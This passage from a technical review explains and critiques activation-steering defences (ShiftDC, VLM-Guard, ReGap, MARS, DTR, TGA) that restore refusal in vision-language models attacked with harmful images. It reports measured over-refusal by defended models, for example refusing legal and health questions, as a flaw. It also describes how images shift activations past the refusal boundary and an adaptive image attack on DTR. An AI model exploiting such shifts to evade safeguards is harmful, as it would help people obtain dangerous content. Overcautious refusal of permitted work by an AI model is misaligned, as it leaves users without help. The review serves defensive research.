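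The comparison also varies both where the edit happens and how much is subtracted in total. Each decoder layer adds to a running vector, so a shift that appears at an early layer carries over to later ones. In the example, subtracting $(2, 2)$ at one layer gives $(-1, 1)$. If the next layer adds nothing and the method subtracts its stored $(2, 2)$ again, the result is $(-3, -1)$, which overshoots the text-only activation. Unless the implementation allows for this, editing more layers subtracts more in total, and a wide range of layers could perform best for that reason alone. Overshooting would also explain the unsafe rates below the text-only level and the confused replies. Editing fewer layers at a higher strength would test this.

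Liu and colleagues also built the vector from VLSafe alone and applied it at strength 1.0. On JailbreakLLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was 6.06%, lower than the 8.33% with the mixed anchor set, so the vector carries over to other harmful requests. But ShareGPT4V's unsafe rates rose from 1.91% to 8.90% on VLSafe and from 3.79% to 6.82% on JailbreakLLMs, which doesn't fit the paper's account of a general improvement.

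All of these requests state the harm in words. The experiments don't test requests where only the picture is harmful, and in that case the text alone triggers no refusal for CMRM to restore.

### ShiftDC: keeping everything except the safety component

Zou and colleagues designed ShiftDC (Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration) for harm in the picture. They replace the image with a caption that the model writes itself, as in their measurements of the shift, and use the request plus caption as the text-only counterpart. At each layer they edit, they subtract only the projection of the modality shift onto $s$:

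$$\hat h = h_{\text{img}} - \frac{(h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{cap}}) \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s .$$

In the example, the shift is $(2, 2)$ and its projection onto $s$ is $\frac{4}{4}(2, 0) = (2, 0)$. The corrected activation is $(1, 3) - (2, 0) = (-1, 3)$. This puts the request back on the harmful side and leaves the second number at 3, whereas full subtraction reset it to 1.

Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ shows what the method does in general. The factor $\|s\|^2$ cancels, and

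$$\hat h \cdot s = h_{\text{img}} \cdot s - (h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{cap}}) \cdot s = h_{\text{cap}} \cdot s .$$

The corrected activation always has the caption's position on the safety axis, and everything at right angles to that axis comes from the image. ShiftDC thus takes the harmfulness of the request from the caption and the rest from the image. The length and sign of $s$ make no difference, so the confusion over signs in this literature doesn't affect the method.

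The correction depends on the quality of the caption. Suppose the model describes a picture of a bomb as a metal cylinder with wires, and the request plus this caption has the activation $(2, 1)$. ShiftDC then moves the image activation from $(1, 3)$ to $(2, 3)$, away from refusal. So if the model can detect the danger in a picture but omits it from the caption, the correction would make refusal less likely. Zou and colleagues prompt the model to describe the image in light of the request, which should make such omissions rarer.

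Because of the same property, a harmless request with an accurate caption gets a harmless position, so the method needs no separate step to decide which inputs to correct. The property also means that repeating the edit has no further effect, provided that the method measures the shift from the current activation. Applied to $(-1, 3)$, the edit returns $(-1, 3)$. This reading is consistent with the method's stated overhead, which is one pass to write the caption and one to read the activations for the request plus caption, in addition to the pass that writes the answer.

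The two extra passes raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average time per response on MM-SafetyBench from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds, an increase of about 76%. CMRM's per-input version added 26% on VLSafe and 2% on JailbreakLLMs, because its extra passes generate no text.

Zou and colleagues edit from a chosen start layer up to layer 32. They measured attack success on MM-SafetyBench for LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B with different start layers. Starting in the middle layers worked best, starting at layer 1 worked worst, and editing only the last ten layers also worked poorly. They suggest that the early layers don't yet represent harm as a clean direction, so $s$ means little there. This is the opposite of CMRM's result, but the two vectors measure different things. An image is present from the first layer, whereas the model takes several layers to work out whether a request is harmful. Like CMRM's layer test,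 this one used a benchmark that also supplies the main results, so the best start layer may suit that benchmark better than others.

### How much refusal ShiftDC restores

In the main results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over all 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, attack success on typographic images fell from 69.3% to 39.7%, below the 49.2% for text-only questions. On generated pictures it fell from 45.4% to 38.0%. These pictures alone hadn't raised attack success above the text-only rate, so there was less to correct.

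These averages combine two very different groups of scenarios. The eight that Zou and colleagues used to compute $s$, such as malware and fraud, are clearly harmful. In the other five, which include political lobbying and legal advice, the model mostly answers even when the request is given as text. The table shows the average of the eight clearly harmful scenarios next to the full average.

| Attack success, % | All 13: no correction | All 13: caption only | All 13: ShiftDC | Clear-cut 8: no correction | Clear-cut 8: caption only | Clear-cut 8: ShiftDC |
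|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 45.4 | 40.3 | 38.0 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Typographic image | 69.3 | 43.0 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Both combined | 70.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 18.8 | 10.3 |

On typographic images, ShiftDC cut attack success from about 53% to 10% for clear-cut harm. In the other five scenarios the average fell only from 96% to 88%, and nearly all of that drop came from political lobbying. This is expected of a method that restores an existing refusal. If the model answers legal questions posed as text, it will still answer them after an image input's activations are moved to the caption's position.

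"Caption only" is ECSO, an earlier defence that replaces the image with a caption. Zou and colleagues skipped its usual first step, a check on whether the response is unsafe, so it replaced every image. This is the most informative comparison because ShiftDC also takes its position on the safety axis from a caption. If that position alone decided whether the model refuses, the two methods should do about equally well. They do on generated pictures, but when pictures and type are combined, ShiftDC's rate is 8.5 points lower in the clear-cut scenarios, an advantage the theory doesn't predict. Part of what the picture still contributes may help the model refuse, or the scoring may favour one kind of reply.

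The text-only rate is a poor baseline for judging ShiftDC. MM-SafetyBench words its text-only questions differently from those it pairs with images, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 59.6% of the text-only questions about malware, compared with 18.8% when the same topic came with a generated picture. A rate below the text-only average therefore doesn't mean that ShiftDC made the model safer than its language model. The text-only rates reported for Qwen-VL-7B are also identical to LLaVA-1.5-7B's in all 13 scenarios, which is almost certainly a copying error because the two have different language models.

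On typographic images, the rate also fell in other models, from 60.5% to 32.1% in LLaVA-1.6-34B and from 74.4% to 45.4% in Qwen-VL-7B. On FigStep, it fell from 62.4% to 8.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 9.7% for ECSO.

ShiftDC's clearest advantage over captions is on ordinary questions, where the picture's details matter. MME contains yes-or-no questions about images, and MM-Vet contains open-ended ones. AdaShield is a defensive prompt that tells the model to check the input first.

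| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No correction | Caption only | AdaShield | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception (out of 2,000) | 1507.4 | 1487.2 | 1501.2 | 1507.4 |
| MME, cognition (out of 800) | 355.7 | 350.9 | 352.8 | 356.2 |
| MM-Vet (out of 100) | 30.5 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 30.4 |

An outside check by Yin and colleagues gives some support. They applied single-layer edits modelled on CMRM and ShiftDC to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the number of correct answers on 98 questions from MMBench, another general test, changed by at most three.

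Zou and colleagues tested for false alarms by asking each model whether harmless requests were harmful, with and without ShiftDC. Across three datasets, ShiftDC changed the share of wrong "yes" answers by between −0.4 and 0 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The largest increase in any model was 1.6 points, for ShareGPT4V on MM-Vet. But this test doesn't measure whether the models refuse the requests, and all three datasets consist of everyday questions, so they have the same weakness as the harmless questions used to test JRS-Rem.

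ShiftDC calculates all its attack success rates using Zou and colleagues' list of refusal keywords, which includes words and phrases as common as "However", "In fact", "avoid" and "responsible". A full set of harmful instructions with a "However" near the end would count as safe. The uncorrected model is scored the same way, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but a correction that only made answers more hedged would look like a strong defence. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a similar phrase-matching method with human labels on 120 responses from text models. The method agreed with the labels 60.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a GPT-3.5 judge.

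The models tested are also old. LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, ShareGPT4V and Qwen-VL date from 2023, and LLaVA-1.6 from early 2024. CMRM was tested only on models from 2023. Some newer models refuse openly harmful text just as often with an image attached, so these methods have little to correct in those cases. Wei and colleagues found that ShiftDC did little against openly harmful requests.

### VLM-Guard: removing the direction itself

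Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-GUARD*, start from the language model inside the vision-language model. (Qin Liu is the first author of this paper and of the one on CMRM.) They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless "How to" questions, many of which differ only in their endings, and subtract the harmless activations from the harmful ones pair by pair. A matrix calculation called singular value decomposition then picks out the main directions in these differences. With a single direction $v$ of length 1, the first step of VLM-Guard is

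$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v ,$$

and with several directions it removes the component along each.

In the example, harmful minus harmless is $(-2, 0)$, so $v = (-1, 0)$. For the image activation, $h \cdot v = -1$ and the result is $(1, 3) - (1, 0) = (0, 3)$. Full subtraction and ShiftDC both return the first number to $-1$, its value in the text version, while VLM-Guard sets it to zero regardless of that value. VLM-Guard's operation also takes the text-only request from $(-1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$ and would set the first number to zero for any harmless request, so that number can no longer be used to tell harmful from harmless requests. The operation is close to the one Arditi and colleagues used to *disable* refusal in text models, though their direction may differ from this one.

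So the second step has to produce the refusals. If $h \cdot v > 0$, VLM-Guard treats the request as harmful and adds a multiple of the component:

$$h^* = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\, v .$$

For the text-only request, $h \cdot v = 1$, so the condition holds, and with $\alpha = 2$ the activation moves from $(-1, 1)$ to $(-3, 1)$, deeper into the harmful side. For the image version, $h \cdot v = -1$, so the activation doesn't change. The method should repair cases where the image has moved a harmful request across the boundary, but the condition classifies those requests as harmless, so the method works only when the image hasn't moved the request that far.

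The two steps also conflict, since the first deletes the component along $v$ and the second enlarges it. Applying the second step to the first step's output would have no effect, because the component would be zero, so the second step must use the original activation. The paper's introduction also describes the push as opposite to the safety direction, while the formula pushes along it.

VLM-Guard takes its condition and choice of layers from InferAligner, a method by Wang and colleagues that corrects harmful inputs with vectors from a separate, safety-trained model. InferAligner adds a constant to the test so that the boundary falls at the average projection of its harmful and harmless examples. VLM-Guard sets the boundary at zero instead, which may not lie between harmful and harmless activations in a real model.

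VLM-Guard applies the first step to the last token at each layer, and the second to all tokens at the layers InferAligner uses, 12 to 23 for a 7B model. Wang and colleagues chose those layers because harmful intent was easy to detect there in both the text model they were correcting and the safety-trained one, and they describe the choice as a rule of thumb. The layers where VLM-Guard pushes towards refusal were therefore chosen for a different vector, without measuring where images change LLaVA's activations, though they span about 41% to 75% of the decoder's depth, which overlaps with the ranges where other studies found refusal.

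The results on LLaVA-1.5-7B are still good. Each test set has 100 harmful requests, and LlamaGuard-7b, a model trained to classify unsafe content, evaluated the responses.

| Attack success, % | No correction | Prompt that reminds the model to be responsible | Prompt that puts safety first | VLM-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 15 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Same text, blank image | 34 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
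| Disguised text | 42 | 38 | 19 | 6 |
| Disguised text, blank image | 46 | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| Requests that need the picture | 72 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

VLM-Guard lowers the rate in the first row from 15% to 4%. A method that repaired only the image's effect would leave that rate unchanged, so VLM-Guard is making the model more cautious in general. The tests count only responses to harmful requests, so they don't measure whether it also refuses harmless ones. To assess quality, the researchers report perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is to another language model. It stayed between about 11 and 14, which suggests that the responses were fluent, but a fluent refusal of a harmless question would score just as well.

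In the InferAligner experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried vectors from the model they were correcting instead of a safety-trained one. Adding these vectors hardly lowered attack success. Subtracting them lowered it, but the replies were often vague or off the point, and scored between 2.5 and 3.5 on a five-point safety scale where 3 means unclear. Their models had little safety training, unlike the one inside LLaVA, so VLM-Guard's vector may well be better.

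*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found that images align with a text refusal direction whether or not they are harmful, and it suggests a way to repair the faulty condition. Re-centring the activations with neutral images moved unsafe inputs towards the refused text requests and safe inputs towards the accepted ones. Like CMRM, this removes an effect common to images, but it does so to prepare the activations for reading the safety direction, whereas in CMRM the removal is the whole correction.

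ShiftDC and VLM-Guard both preserve the part of the image's effect at right angles to their chosen direction, on the assumption that it is harmless visual information. In the example, this is the $(0, 2)$ that ShiftDC preserves. Guo and colleagues treat the part of the shift at right angles to the refusal direction as a problem in its own right, which they call drift and aim to correct.

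## Adjusting the correction to each input

Removing drift also removes much of what the model has taken from the picture. Any correction that treats every input alike has a similar problem. A question about a bar chart gets the same edit as a request for help with fraud, and an edit strong enough to stop the model from helping with fraud usually damages the answer about the chart.

Guo and colleagues measured this side effect with plain refusal steering, which adds a text-derived refusal vector at every layer with one fixed strength. They used Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model that accepts text, images, audio and video. Steering cut the average attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in many formats, from 65.7% to 3.3%. It also cut accuracy on OmniBench, a set of four-option questions that require both an image and a sound clip, from 32.4% to 15.0%. Guessing would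 give 25%, and the scorer marks a reply without a recognisable option as wrong, so the model was probably refusing many harmless questions or writing nonsense.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found a similar trade-off in vision-language models. As the steering strength rose, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B refused more unsafe images but also more safe ones. Steering Gemma3-4B at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4% of safe images.

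Correcting only selected inputs avoids much of this loss. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang et al., 2025) reports that adding a safety prefix to every input cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success from 62.8% to 21.2% but also lowered its MM-Vet score from 28.1 to 9.2. Adding the prefix only to inputs that a trained classifier flagged as harmful kept attack success at 21.2% and brought the MM-Vet score back to 27.8. The full method also steers near layer 15, using a vector computed for each input and a strength set by the classifier, and it reduced attack success to 5.9%. The methods below try to adapt the correction without training a separate classifier.

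### Drift and the loss of separation

Omni-SafetyBench expresses each of 972 harmful requests in 24 combinations of text, image, audio and video. Guo and colleagues used 472 of the requests for calibration and the rest for testing. At each layer they averaged the difference between the multimodal and text-only activations for the same request, which gives a raw shift $g_{\text{raw}}$. They then removed the part along the refusal direction:

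$$g^\ell = g^\ell_{\text{raw}} - \frac{g^\ell_{\text{raw}} \cdot r^\ell}{\|r^\ell\|^2}\, r^\ell .$$

In the previous section's two-number example, the image shifted a harmful request's activation by $(2, 2)$, from $(-1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, and the first number measured how harmless the request looked. If the refusal direction lies along the first number, the drift is $(0, 2)$. ShiftDC subtracts $(2, 0)$ and keeps $(0, 2)$, while Guo and colleagues subtract $(0, 2)$ and keep $(2, 0)$. Removing all the drift gives $(1, 1)$, where the request looks exactly as harmless as it did at $(1, 3)$. If this restores refusal, the change has to happen after the edited layer.

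Each input now has two coordinates at a layer, its position along the refusal direction, $h \cdot r$, and its drift, $h \cdot g$. Guo and colleagues moved a window along the drift axis and measured how well refused and answered harmful inputs inside the window separated along $r$. They call this conditional refusal separability and compute it with a standard clustering measure, the silhouette coefficient. For one input, let $a$ be the average distance along $r$ to the other inputs in its own group and $b$ the average distance to the inputs in the other group. Its score is

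$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

and the coefficient is the average score in the window, between −1 and 1. Suppose the refused inputs in a window sit at 5 and 6 and the answered ones at 1 and 2. The coefficient is then about 0.75. If the refused inputs sit at 3 and 5 and the answered ones at 2 and 4, it is −0.25, and position along $r$ says little about whether the model refused.

Guo and colleagues found that separability fell and attack success rose as drift increased in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. They also estimated a separate refusal direction for each input format, and these directions were very similar, especially at the final layer. So the text-derived direction still seems right for images, but the inputs spread out less along it.

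Input format complicates this result. Guo and colleagues report that inputs in the same format have similar drift whether or not the model refuses them, and that image-only inputs drift furthest in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Differences in drift therefore largely reflect differences in format, and a model could fail on image-only requests for other reasons, such as misreading the request. Drift also can't explain why a model refuses one image request and answers another with the same drift. Separate curves for each format would show how much of the relationship remains.

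### A repair that appears only in later layers

To test for a causal effect, Guo and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the drift at every layer, $h' = h - \lambda g$. Because $g$ is at right angles to $r$,

$$h' \cdot r = h \cdot r - \lambda\, g \cdot r = h \cdot r ,$$

so the edit itself leaves the refusal reading at that layer unchanged. Attack success nevertheless generally fell as $\lambda$ increased. Small values sometimes improved accuracy on ordinary questions, and large ones reduced it. A random vector of the same length, the control that Wei and colleagues used for their direction, would show whether the drift direction matters or whether any disturbance of that size would do.

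To find where refusal recovers, they compared two passes over the same input, one unedited and one with a small drift correction in the earlier layers. The self-rectification score is the change in the refusal reading at a later layer:

$$S^\ell(x) = \frac{\tilde h^\ell(x) \cdot r^\ell - h_0^\ell(x) \cdot r^\ell}{\|r^\ell\|},$$

where $h_0$ comes from the unedited pass and $\tilde h$ from the edited one. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B the score grew in the middle-to-late layers for harmful inputs and changed little for harmless ones. It grew most for harmful inputs that the model had originally answered. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise the harm again once part of the drift is gone.

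Some of this change may have a simpler explanation than a recovery. Changes carry over from layer to layer, so a vector subtracted at layer 10 is still partly present at layer 24. The vector is at right angles to layer 10's refusal direction, but layer 24 has a different refusal direction, so the subtraction can move the reading there without any new judgment by the model. This carry-over would be roughly the same for every input, though, so it can't easily explain why harmful and harmless inputs respond differently. That difference is the better evidence for Guo and colleagues' explanation.

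### ReGap

ReGap turns the score into a rule for choosing the strength of the correction:

1. Run the input up to a diagnostic layer and record the refusal reading.
2. Run it again with a drift correction of strength 0.1 and compute $S$ at the same layer.
3. If $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, choose the larger strength $\lambda_1$. Otherwise choose the smaller strength $\lambda_2$.
4. Run the whole input with $h' = h - \alpha g$ at every layer, where $\alpha$ is the chosen strength, and let the model write its answer without further edits.

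Guo and colleagues used the calibration requests and harmless instructions to set the layer, threshold and strengths separately for each model and type of input. For images with text, the diagnostic layer was 24 in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 19 in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and 24 in Qwen3-Omni-30B. The larger strengths, which apply to inputs that ReGap treats as harmful, were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 in the same order, so ReGap subtracts only a fraction of the average drift even from those inputs.

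All nine published thresholds are negative, so an input can get the stronger correction even if its refusal reading fell during the probe, as long as it did not fall too far. The score is a relative measure for separating harmful from harmless inputs, and a high score does not necessarily mean movement towards refusal.

The published strengths also probably contain an error. For audio with text in MiniCPM-o-4.5, the larger strength is 0 and the smaller is −0.10, so ReGap should leave inputs it flags as harmful unchanged and add drift to the others. The gate flagged 99% of harmful inputs in this setting, yet the reported attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 16.6%, which an edit of zero can't produce.

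The table gives attack success and accuracy in percent. The ShiftDC results are for Guo and colleagues' version, which replaces the text safety direction with their refusal direction and adds an adjustable strength.

| Model and method | Omni-SafetyBench, attack success | MM-SafetyBench, attack success | OmniBench, accuracy | MMMU-Pro, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, no correction | 65.7 | 76.8 | 32.4 | 25.0 |
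| Refusal steering | 3.3 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| ShiftDC | 33.1 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| ReGap | 20.8 | 14.2 | 34.8 | 25.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, no correction | 64.1 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 43.4 |
| Refusal steering | 19.0 | 23.6 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| ShiftDC | 47.1 | 57.6 | 47.6 | 42.5 |
| ReGap | 27.8 | 65.4 | 49.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, no correction | 54.5 | 58.1 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Refusal steering | 25.5 | 21.0 | 35.6 | 25.6 |
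| ShiftDC | 29.2 | 26.9 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| ReGap | 27.5 | 36.3 | 49.6 | 50.6 |

On Omni-SafetyBench, ReGap beat ShiftDC in all three models, but by less than two points in Qwen3-Omni-30B. On MM-SafetyBench, it beat ShiftDC only in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. ReGap lowered MiniCPM-o-4.5's attack success rate there only from 69.8% to 65.4%, while ShiftDC lowered it to 57.6%.

The gate doesn't seem to have caused this failure. Guo and colleagues report how many harmful image inputs it missed in each model, and the counts and percentages fit a test set of 1,932 inputs, which matches the 644 MM-SafetyBench requests they sampled in three image formats. The gate missed none in MiniCPM-o-4.5, so ReGap apparently applied its stronger correction to the harmful inputs, and the model still answered most of them. The drift vector may not fit the images in MM-SafetyBench, because it came from Omni-SafetyBench, where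 attack success on MiniCPM-o-4.5's image inputs fell from 86.4% to 30.6%.

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's 14.2% has a different problem, in that the benchmark counts as safe refusals that many users would call over-refusals. The five MM-SafetyBench scenarios that Zou and colleagues set aside, such as legal and health advice, make up about 250 of the 644 sampled requests. At 14.2%, the model answered only about 91 of the 644, so it must have refused more than 60% of the 250 even if it refused everything else. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions would not reveal these refusals.

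The scoring on Omni-SafetyBench is better than in most of this research. A judge model first decides whether each response shows that the model understood the request, and the rate includes only responses that pass this check, so a confused reply isn't counted as a refusal. The judge agreed with human annotators on 95.8% of 550 responses.

The extra passes raised Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's average time per response from 3.25 to 4.11 seconds. Qwen3-Omni-30B's average fell from 6.07 to 3.90 seconds, probably because refusals are short. Guo and colleagues list two limitations, the amount of calibration and the use of a single drift vector for images, audio and video.

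### MARS: re-centring before steering

MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), introduced in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, takes nearly the opposite approach. It pushes the activation directly along a refusal direction, but only when the activation already points that way. This direction $\hat d$, scaled to length 1, is the average activation over 100 or fewer harmful text requests that the model refuses minus the average over harmless ones that it answers. MARS needs no harmful images.

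Because even harmless images align with this direction, MARS first subtracts what images have in common. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 randomly coloured images at the chosen layer and subtracted this average, $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, from the input's activation:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}, \qquad s = \max(0,\; h_c \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d .$$

If $h_c$ points away from refusal, $s$ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise MARS measures the distance from $h_c$ to the average accepted text request and to the average refused one. The smaller distance, $\rho$, sets the strength:

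$$h' = h + \frac{\rho}{\|s\| + \epsilon}\, s ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The aim is to keep the edited activation within a region that text examples cover.

Suppose $\hat d = (1, 0)$, the neutral images average $(4, 0)$, and the refused and accepted text averages are $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ after centring. A harmful picture gives $(5, 2)$ and a harmless one gives $(3, 2)$, so both point towards refusal before centring. Centring changes them to $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$. MARS doesn't change the harmless one, which now points away from refusal. The harmful one is 2.8 from the refused average and 4.5 from the accepted average, so MARS pushes it 2.8 towards refusal.

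Dividing by $\|s\|$ makes the step always about $\rho$ long, however strongly the activation points towards refusal. An ambiguous picture at $(0.1, 2)$ after centring would get a push of 3.5, which is longer than the push for the clearly harmful one. The gate is therefore close to an on/off switch, so a harmless input that falls slightly on the wrong side receives a full correction.

MARS edits a single layer, which it chooses from text alone. For each layer, it computes three scores on a separate set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The first is the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction computed from the new requests. The second is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each request to the nearer of the harmful and harmless averages. The third is how far harmless requests lie, on average, on the safe side of the midpoint between those averages. MARS rescales the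 scores to the same range, adds them and picks the layer with the highest total. The published formula for the accuracy score has a sign error that counts harmful requests as correctly classified when they lie nearer the harmless average. Comparing the distances directly avoids this error.

The table gives the chosen layers and the results in percent. In the ViSU test, the model captions safe and unsafe images. MMMU is a set of exam-style questions about images.

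| Model | Layer | Unsafe images refused, before → after | Safe images refused, after | MM-SafetyBench refusals, before → after | MMMU accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 26 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 1.3 | 23.7 → 32.5 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 22 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 7.3 | 39.8 → 81.3 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 25 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 10.3 | 26.3 → 55.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 2.2 | 46.3 → 85.3 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
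| Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.6 | 45.2 → 76.9 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

These are recent models, and the gains are large in most of them. The claim that MARS preserves ability holds except for Qwen3.5-9B, whose MMMU accuracy fell by 12.6 points and whose accuracy on the harder MMMU-Pro fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. The researchers describe this as modest over-refusal. The model refused only 0.6% of safe images, so a captioning test with harmless pictures can miss a serious loss of ability.

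Centring is the main safeguard against refusing safe inputs. Without it, Molmo2-8B refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL3.5-8B refused 63.9%. Eight coloured images were enough to estimate the average. Steering at every layer instead of the chosen one cut InternVL3.5-8B's MMMU-Pro accuracy from 36.5% to 18.0% and reduced refusal of unsafe images to nearly zero in Gemma3-4B and Molmo2-8B. Removing the gate barely changed refusal in any model and lowered MMMU-Pro accuracy by up to about two points.

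The method also raised refusal rates on harmful videos paired with harmless-sounding questions, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5-8B. The researchers count refusals with a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". They also treat any refusal to caption an unsafe image as a success, although a careful description would sometimes be the better response.

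### Turning down individual image tokens

*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind *HiddenDetect*) introduces DTR, which gives each image token a weight between 0 and 1 and lowers the weights of the tokens that move the request towards the harmless side. DTR doesn't add or subtract a vector and, unlike ShiftDC, doesn't need a caption.

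Let $x(w)$ be the input with its image tokens multiplied by the weights $w$, $f$ the last-token activation at one layer, and $s$ the text safety direction, which Jiang and colleagues call the refusal direction. They define the reversal safety-relevant shift as the furthest that reweighting can move the activation back towards harmful:

$$\Delta^*(x) = \max_{w \in [0,1]^n} \frac{\left[f(x) - f(x(w))\right] \cdot s}{\|s\|} .$$

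They expected this value to be large when an image hides harmful content and small for an ordinary question. They compared 100 harmful inputs from HADES with 100 harmless ones from MM-Vet, and the harmful ones had much larger values. The two sets also differ in image style and wording, so the gap may not be due to harm alone.

For each input, DTR then looks for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{f(x(w)) \cdot s}{\|s\|} + \lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x(w))\| .$$

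The first term moves the request towards the harmful side. The second penalises any change in the activation, to keep activations for ordinary questions roughly as they were. All weights start at 1. After four optimisation steps, DTR drops the tokens with the lowest weights, about 20% of them in the recommended setting, and the model answers from the rest.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AdaShield is the defensive prompt described earlier.

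| Test set and image type | No defence | AdaShield | ShiftDC | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, picture with printed text and optimised noise | 80.8 | 10.3 | 32.4 | 9.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture with printed text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| JailbreakV-28K, blank image | 47.3 | 9.1 | 29.1 | 7.3 |

DTR is only slightly safer than the AdaShield prompt, but it reduces the model's abilities less. In a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, the recognition score on MM-Vet stayed at 50.3 with DTR and fell to 36.2 with AdaShield. DTR lowered the maths score, though, from 29.2 to 23.8. It increased response time by about a tenth, while ShiftDC nearly tripled it.

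The ShiftDC figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. Wei and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B with ShiftDC had an attack success rate of 72.9% on HADES, but here it is 32.4%. The images and scoring differ, and the implementations may too, so a published margin over ShiftDC depends heavily on who ran the test.

It is also unclear how much DTR's result depends on the safety direction. Its optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight should fall much below 0.96 in four steps at the reported rate of 0.01. In the Llama 2 version, a rate of 0.001, which allows changes of less than half a percent, still cut attack success on HADES from 56.9% to 22.8%. Reading the direction at layer 1, where a model has hardly begun to represent harm, cut attack success to 27.6%, compared with 15.9% at layer 14. Such small weight changes shouldn't have so large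 an effect. Dropping tokens might explain it, but Jiang and colleagues report that the share of tokens dropped hardly affects attack success. Dropping the same number of tokens at random would be a useful control.

Jiang and colleagues compare DTR with lowering every token's weight equally, but only on one harmless question about a photograph of a man and a dog in a burning building. With every weight at 0.5, the model mentioned a fire extinguisher, which they mark as a hallucination because the photograph contains none. With DTR the model also mentioned a fire extinguisher, but they mark that answer as accurate.

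The measured effect of DTR also depends on the scorer. Jiang and colleagues say that it reduced judged harmfulness from 66.5% to 7.4% on harmful text paired with safe images. Their detailed results show that these figures come from matching refusal phrases, and that the rate fell only from 4.7% to 3.1% when GPT-4o was the judge. The uncorrected model used a stock refusal for only about a third of the requests, but GPT-4o rarely judged its replies harmful.

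They also tested an attacker who knows how DTR works and optimises the image to keep the reversal shift small. On 50 HADES requests, this raised attack success against the defended model from 12% to 18%, a difference of three requests. Against the undefended model, the same attack succeeded 68% of the time.

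## Training the model so that images produce text-like activations

ReGap, MARS and the other run-time corrections leave the model unchanged and repair each input separately. A developer can instead train the model to refuse harmful images. The most thorough attempt, text-guided alignment (TGA), changes visual training itself so that an image produces activations like those of its caption. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed TGA in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* after diagnosing mismatched activations.

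### The loss behind text-guided alignment

Ordinary visual training scores only the words of the model's answer, so the activations for an image can take any form that produces the right answer. TGA adds a target for the activations, which requires two texts for each training image. LLaVA-1.5-13B writes a caption, and the retrieval model BEIT-3 picks the most closely related text from a collection of about 1.16 million. Nearly all of these are captions of other images, with little harmful content, but the collection also includes 5,000 harmful texts that Vicuna-13B generated.

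Each training step runs the model twice. The first run reads the caption alone, and TGA records its activations at every decoder layer. TGA computes no gradients in this run, so the step can't close the gap by moving the caption's activations towards the image's. The second run reads the retrieved text, the image and the instruction, in that order. Let $\bar C_j$, $\bar R_j$ and $\bar I_j$ be the activations at layer $j$, averaged over the tokens of the caption, the retrieved text and the image. TGA uses two cosines,

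$$a_j = \cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j), \qquad b_j = \cos(\bar R_j, \bar C_j),$$

and adds up the following over all $N$ decoder layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[-a_j + \log\left(1 + e^{-(a_j - b_j)}\right)\right].$$

The term $-a_j$ falls as the image's activation turns towards the caption's. The logarithm falls as the image gets closer to the caption than the retrieved text is. The retrieved text describes a similar but different picture, so the image's own caption should match the image better. If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$ at one layer, that layer contributes $-0.3 + 0.85 = 0.55$. If training raises $a$ to 0.7, the contribution drops to $-0.7 + 0.64 = -0.06$.

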